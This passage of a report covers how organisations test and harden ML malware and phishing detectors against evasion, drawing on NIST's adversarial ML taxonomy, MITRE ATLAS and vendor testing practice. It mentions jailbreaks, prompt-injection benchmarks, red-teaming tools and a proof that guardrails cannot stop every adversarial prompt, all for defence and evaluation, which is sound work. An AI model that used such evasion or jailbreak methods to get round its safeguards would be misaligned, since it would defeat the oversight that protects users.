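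Newer testing tools tend to address attacks on generative AI. In their chapter on that subject, Vassilev and colleagues name two open-source tools, Garak and PyRIT, and list benchmarks for jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a language model ignore its rules, and for prompt injection against AI agents. These resources are useful if an organisation has a language model read suspicious messages or code. The chapter on predictive AI, which covers malware and spam classifiers, has no comparable list.

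### Tools that harden a model

IBM's library also contains the 31 evasion defences that Eykholt and colleagues counted in 2024. All of them are input filters or changes to the model. An organisation can put a filter in front of a model it does not control, but changing the model usually means retraining or rebuilding it. The user must still decide which of an attacker's alterations a defence should cover and how many extra false alarms the organisation can tolerate, which requires understanding both the model and the attackers.

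Vassilev and colleagues consider three kinds of defence resilient enough to be promising, including adversarial training and randomised smoothing. Adversarial training needs labelled files, a supply of realistic attacks and a lot of computing time. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the most common verdict. Its guarantee covers small changes, so it suits images better than programs. The malware detectors that delete bytes or vote on chunks of a file adapt the same idea.

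The third is formal verification, in which software proves that no input within set limits can change the model's answer. It is slow, hard to apply to large networks, and handles only some of the operations that neural networks use. Vassilev and colleagues note that, because of the cost, organisations mainly use formal methods when regulations require it, even in aviation and cryptography, where these methods have a long history. All three approaches lose some accuracy or need extra computation, and Vassilev and colleagues call the design of accurate models that resist evasion an open problem.

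A hardened model can also lose some of its protection when it is deployed. Developers often compress a model to run quickly on a laptop or phone, for example by storing its weights as 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. According to Vassilev and colleagues, a compressed model inherits the weaknesses of the original and may gain new ones, because the lower precision amplifies errors. A team should therefore test the version that its users run, even if the developer has tested the full-sized one.

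### Products that filter or monitor inputs

A filter that recognises altered inputs before they reach the detector is about as hard to build as a detector that withstands them. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof by Tramèr that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to classifying them robustly. They also cite an impossibility result for recognising unfamiliar inputs that overlap with familiar ones, as altered malware can overlap with harmless files.

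Monitoring for repeated evasion attempts is more practical. If the detector records what it flagged and who sent it, a security team can use its ordinary logging software to look for accounts or devices with unusually many flagged files. This requires no knowledge of machine learning or access to the model. However, it misses an attacker who searches for a way to evade detection on a private copy of the detector.

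A second detection product that uses different evidence can also help, but the buyer pays for two products and must handle false alarms from both. The buyer should test them together, in case they miss the same altered files.

### Catalogues of attacks

MITRE ATLAS, the catalogue that includes the Chinese tax fraud, describes an attack as a series of tactics, or steps towards the attacker's goal. Eykholt and colleagues place evasion in the middle of that series. A team can use the catalogue to look for earlier steps it could block, such as an attacker obtaining a copy of the model or probing it with queries. The team needs an analyst who knows how the organisation's systems fit together, but it doesn't need access to a model.

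Several entries in the catalogue concern security models. Besides the Cylance and Proofpoint cases, Vassilev and colleagues mention Palo Alto Networks' reports of attacks on two detectors, one for malware communicating with its controllers and one for the machine-generated domain names that botnets use. They describe the catalogue's attacks on malware and mail detectors as demonstrations that did not lead to attacks in the wild. An organisation can use the entries to help choose what to test, but cannot tell from them how common an attack is or whether a particular product has the same weakness.

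The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues adds a shared vocabulary, with an identifier for each type of attack, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion and NISTAML.025 for black-box evasion. The organisations that Microsoft interviewed for its 2020 paper lacked a common catalogue of attacks, which ATLAS and the taxonomy now largely provide. If companies used the identifiers in incident reports, evasion attacks would also be easier to count, although unrecognised attacks would still be missed.

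### What NIST says about the limits of defences

In the March 2025 edition of the taxonomy, NIST AI 100-2, Vassilev and colleagues write that many machine-learning tasks have no algorithm with proven security, which makes designing defences "an inherently ad hoc and fallible process". They also say that research papers on defences are routinely impossible to compare because the papers use different assumptions and methods. They call for standard benchmarks, and for researchers to try to break their own defences before publishing them.

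The taxonomy still recommends testing before deployment, because testing can prevent many attacks and make the rest require more effort or skill than most attackers have. Dalvi and colleagues made the same economic argument about spam. But the taxonomy is voluntary and deliberately leaves open how an organisation should decide whether to use a model. It also recommends no acceptable level of risk, so a manager can't use it to determine whether a 5% evasion rate is good enough.

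More recent work on theoretical limits concerns language models. According to a NIST news release (2026), Vassilev published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails, the rules that keep an AI system from producing forbidden content, can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof builds on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931, which show that a system with a finite number of rules cannot prove everything. NIST says the result supports a move to continuous monitoring and updating.

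The proof gives an organisation that uses a language model to analyse suspicious files good reason to distrust any product that promises complete protection. It does not show that every malware detector must fail in the same way. A monotonic classifier can resist every possible addition to a file, because its guarantee covers a limited kind of change. The proof also does not provide a method for finding a prompt that works or an estimate of how long an attacker's search would take.

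On 9 November 2026, Vassilev and colleagues published a draft successor to the taxonomy, SP 2400-102, with comments due by 18 December. The 2025 edition divides attacks into those on predictive AI, which includes most security models, and those on generative AI. Evasion is still a keyword in the new draft, but a bulletin from NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on agentic systems, with a new index for them. (AI appears in the documents as "SI", for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI.) The bulletin announces no new defence against evasion and no benchmark for detectors. Organisations that rely on malware or spam models could use the comment period to ask for one.

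### Guidance on managing risk and incidents

NIST's guidance on running an organisation's security is broader. On 16 December 2025 it released a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which applies its widely used Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* describes three focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. A malware detector belongs in the first two because it needs protection and protects the organisation. The draft gives each recommended outcome a priority from 1 to 3.

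The comment period ended on 30 January 2026, and NIST planned to consider the responses before issuing an initial public draft. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* notes that the profile is nonbinding but could become a benchmark that regulators and plaintiffs use to judge a company's diligence. The profile covers both predictive and language models, and it applies to organisations that buy AI as well as those that build it. It could therefore give buyers a reason to ask vendors about evasion, but its list of desirable outcomes and priorities does not measure how well a detector resists evasion.

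NIST also plans to revise SP 800-61, its core guidance on incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* says Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. NIST may also update SP 800-92, its guidance on logs, to include events in a model's life cycle and evidence for investigations. These records could help investigators work out why a detector missed a malicious file.

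The plans follow a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants, much of it about AI agents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants warned that AI systems may give different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. Incidents involving many malware classifiers are easier to reproduce, because the same version of the model always gives a file the same score. But investigators need the file and the exact version that examined it, so the organisation or its vendor has to keep both.

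### When the detector comes from a vendor

An organisation that buys its detector usually cannot see the features or training data, or retrain the model, so most hardening methods are available only to the vendor. The table shows how the buyer's options depend on what it can access.

| Access to the detector | What the organisation can test | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to the model and training data | White-box and black-box attacks, at any threshold | Features, training, threshold and surrounding layers |
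| Can submit files and see scores | Black-box attacks guided by scores | Surrounding layers, and the threshold if the product allows it |
| Can submit files and see only verdicts | Black-box attacks guided by verdicts | Surrounding layers and any settings the vendor offers |
| Sees only alarms on normal traffic | A few planted test files or messages | Surrounding layers and any settings the vendor offers |

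Even a buyer with little access to a model can often limit what outsiders learn about it, as Proofpoint's customers could without changing the model. It can also report missed files to the vendor, but must then wait for an update, which may not catch similar files.

A vendor may replace its model without telling customers, and the new version may miss files that the old one detected. The buyer can check for this by keeping a collection of previously detected files, including altered ones, and scanning them again after each update. Signatures may catch those exact files even if the new model misses them, so the collection should also include freshly altered versions that the vendor has never received.

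Some licences can make testing harder by forbidding reverse engineering or the publication of test results. A vendor may also treat thousands of test queries as an attack and suspend the account. A criminal with a copy of the same product will ignore these terms, so the customer may end up knowing less about its weaknesses than the criminal does. The buyer should get written permission to test, preferably before signing the contract, when it has the most bargaining power.

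The contract can also cover what happens after an attack. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in the NIST workshop saw a need for stronger terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities. For a detector, such terms could require the vendor to warn customers about a working bypass, say when a fix will arrive, and keep the model version that examined a missed file. Small companies may not be able to negotiate these terms, but they can ask the vendor for its test results. A vendor can share an evasion rate and the test conditions without revealing which features the model uses.

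### Checking a claim of resistance

If a vendor claims that its product stops 99% of evasion attempts, the buyer should ask what percentage of the original malicious files had at least one altered version that escaped detection, and how many attempts were allowed per file. For example, a tester might make 100 altered versions of each of 300 malicious files that the product detects, and the product might stop 29,700 of the 30,000 versions. The 300 that escape could all come from just three files, which would make the evasion rate per original file 1%, and an attacker with any of the other 297 files would have failed. But if one version of every file escaped, the rate would be 100%, and an attacker with 100 attempts would always succeed.

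The buyer also needs to know which alterations the tester used, whether the vendor had trained the product on the same ones, whether the files still worked after being altered, and whether the tester used the product's answers to choose further alterations. The test should cover the whole product and record which layer stopped each file and whether anyone received an alarm.

Testing the product both offline and online shows how much the checks on the vendor's servers add. The offline result shows how the product would perform against an attacker who searches for evasions on a disconnected copy, while the online result includes any server checks. Because a connected product may send test files to the vendor, the tester needs new files for each round. Otherwise, the product may detect a file in a later round only because the vendor has already seen it.

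The tester should measure false positives at the same settings, using files from the buyer's own systems. Internal tools and unusual business software matter most, because the vendor is least likely to have seen them. If the product raises no alarm on 3,000 randomly chosen harmless files, the buyer can be about 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 0.1%. To confirm a rate below 0.001%, which Kaspersky set for its experimental network, the buyer would need about 300,000 files without an alarm.

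Small samples are just as unreliable for measuring evasion. If five of 100 malicious files get through, the true rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 11%, so a rival product that lets ten of 100 through may be no worse.

Even precise figures may not show which product is best. Suppose product A has an evasion rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, while product B has rates of 5% and 0.5%. In an organisation that scans 100,000 harmless files a day, A would raise 100 false alarms and B would raise 500. Neither product is better on both measures, so the choice depends on how many alarms the staff can investigate. A third product with an evasion rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 0.5% would be a poor choice, because A and B each match it on one measure and beat it on the other. Vassilev and colleagues recommend comparing defences in this way, on several qualities at once.

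NIST's early 2026 draft guide to benchmarks, AI 800-2, was written for language models, but some of its advice applies to evasion testing. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), the guide recommends that evaluators first state what they want to measure and how they will use the result, and it describes automated benchmarks as best suited to tasks that stay stable over time. Evasion changes over time as attackers change their methods, so a fixed set of altered files can reveal known weaknesses but becomes less informative as vendors learn to detect those files.

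Most organisations would have to hire specialists to test a malware detector against evasion, because altering live malware safely requires an isolated network and people who understand program files. A phishing filter is cheaper to check, since staff can send harmless imitations of fraudulent messages to a test mailbox and vary the wording, links and images.

### Independent product tests

Independent laboratories could spread the cost of testing over many buyers. Two established laboratories, AV-TEST and AV-Comparatives, regularly publish how much malware antivirus products stop and how many harmless files they flag. These results help buyers compare products under ordinary conditions. Some malware in circulation may already be tuned to evade popular products, but to measure how well a product resists a persistent attacker, a tester must keep altering files in response to the product's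 verdicts.

On 28 April 2026 the testing company NSS Labs (2026) announced a method for testing what it calls AI protection systems. The method covers attacks on AI applications, mainly those built on language models. Its eight test areas include prompt injection, data leaks, the security of AI agents, how accurately a product enforces policies, and performance at scale. The announcement does not mention evasion of malware or phishing detectors, so a good result would not show that a mail filter or antivirus product resists altered inputs.

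Parts of the method would still suit a test of detectors. NSS Labs does not let vendors see all the test cases in advance, which makes it harder for them to prepare for the test instead of for real attacks. It also plans to run hundreds of thousands of attack variations. Its rule of testing each product against the features its vendor advertises would be less helpful, because a malware detector's vendor could avoid a poor evasion result by making no claim about evasion.

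A published test would be useful to buyers only if it gave each product's evasion rate per original file, the number of attempts, the kinds of alteration and the false positive rate at the same settings. It would also need to state the product's version and the test date, since an update could change any of the results. A laboratory could publish these figures without helping criminals much if it kept the altered files private.
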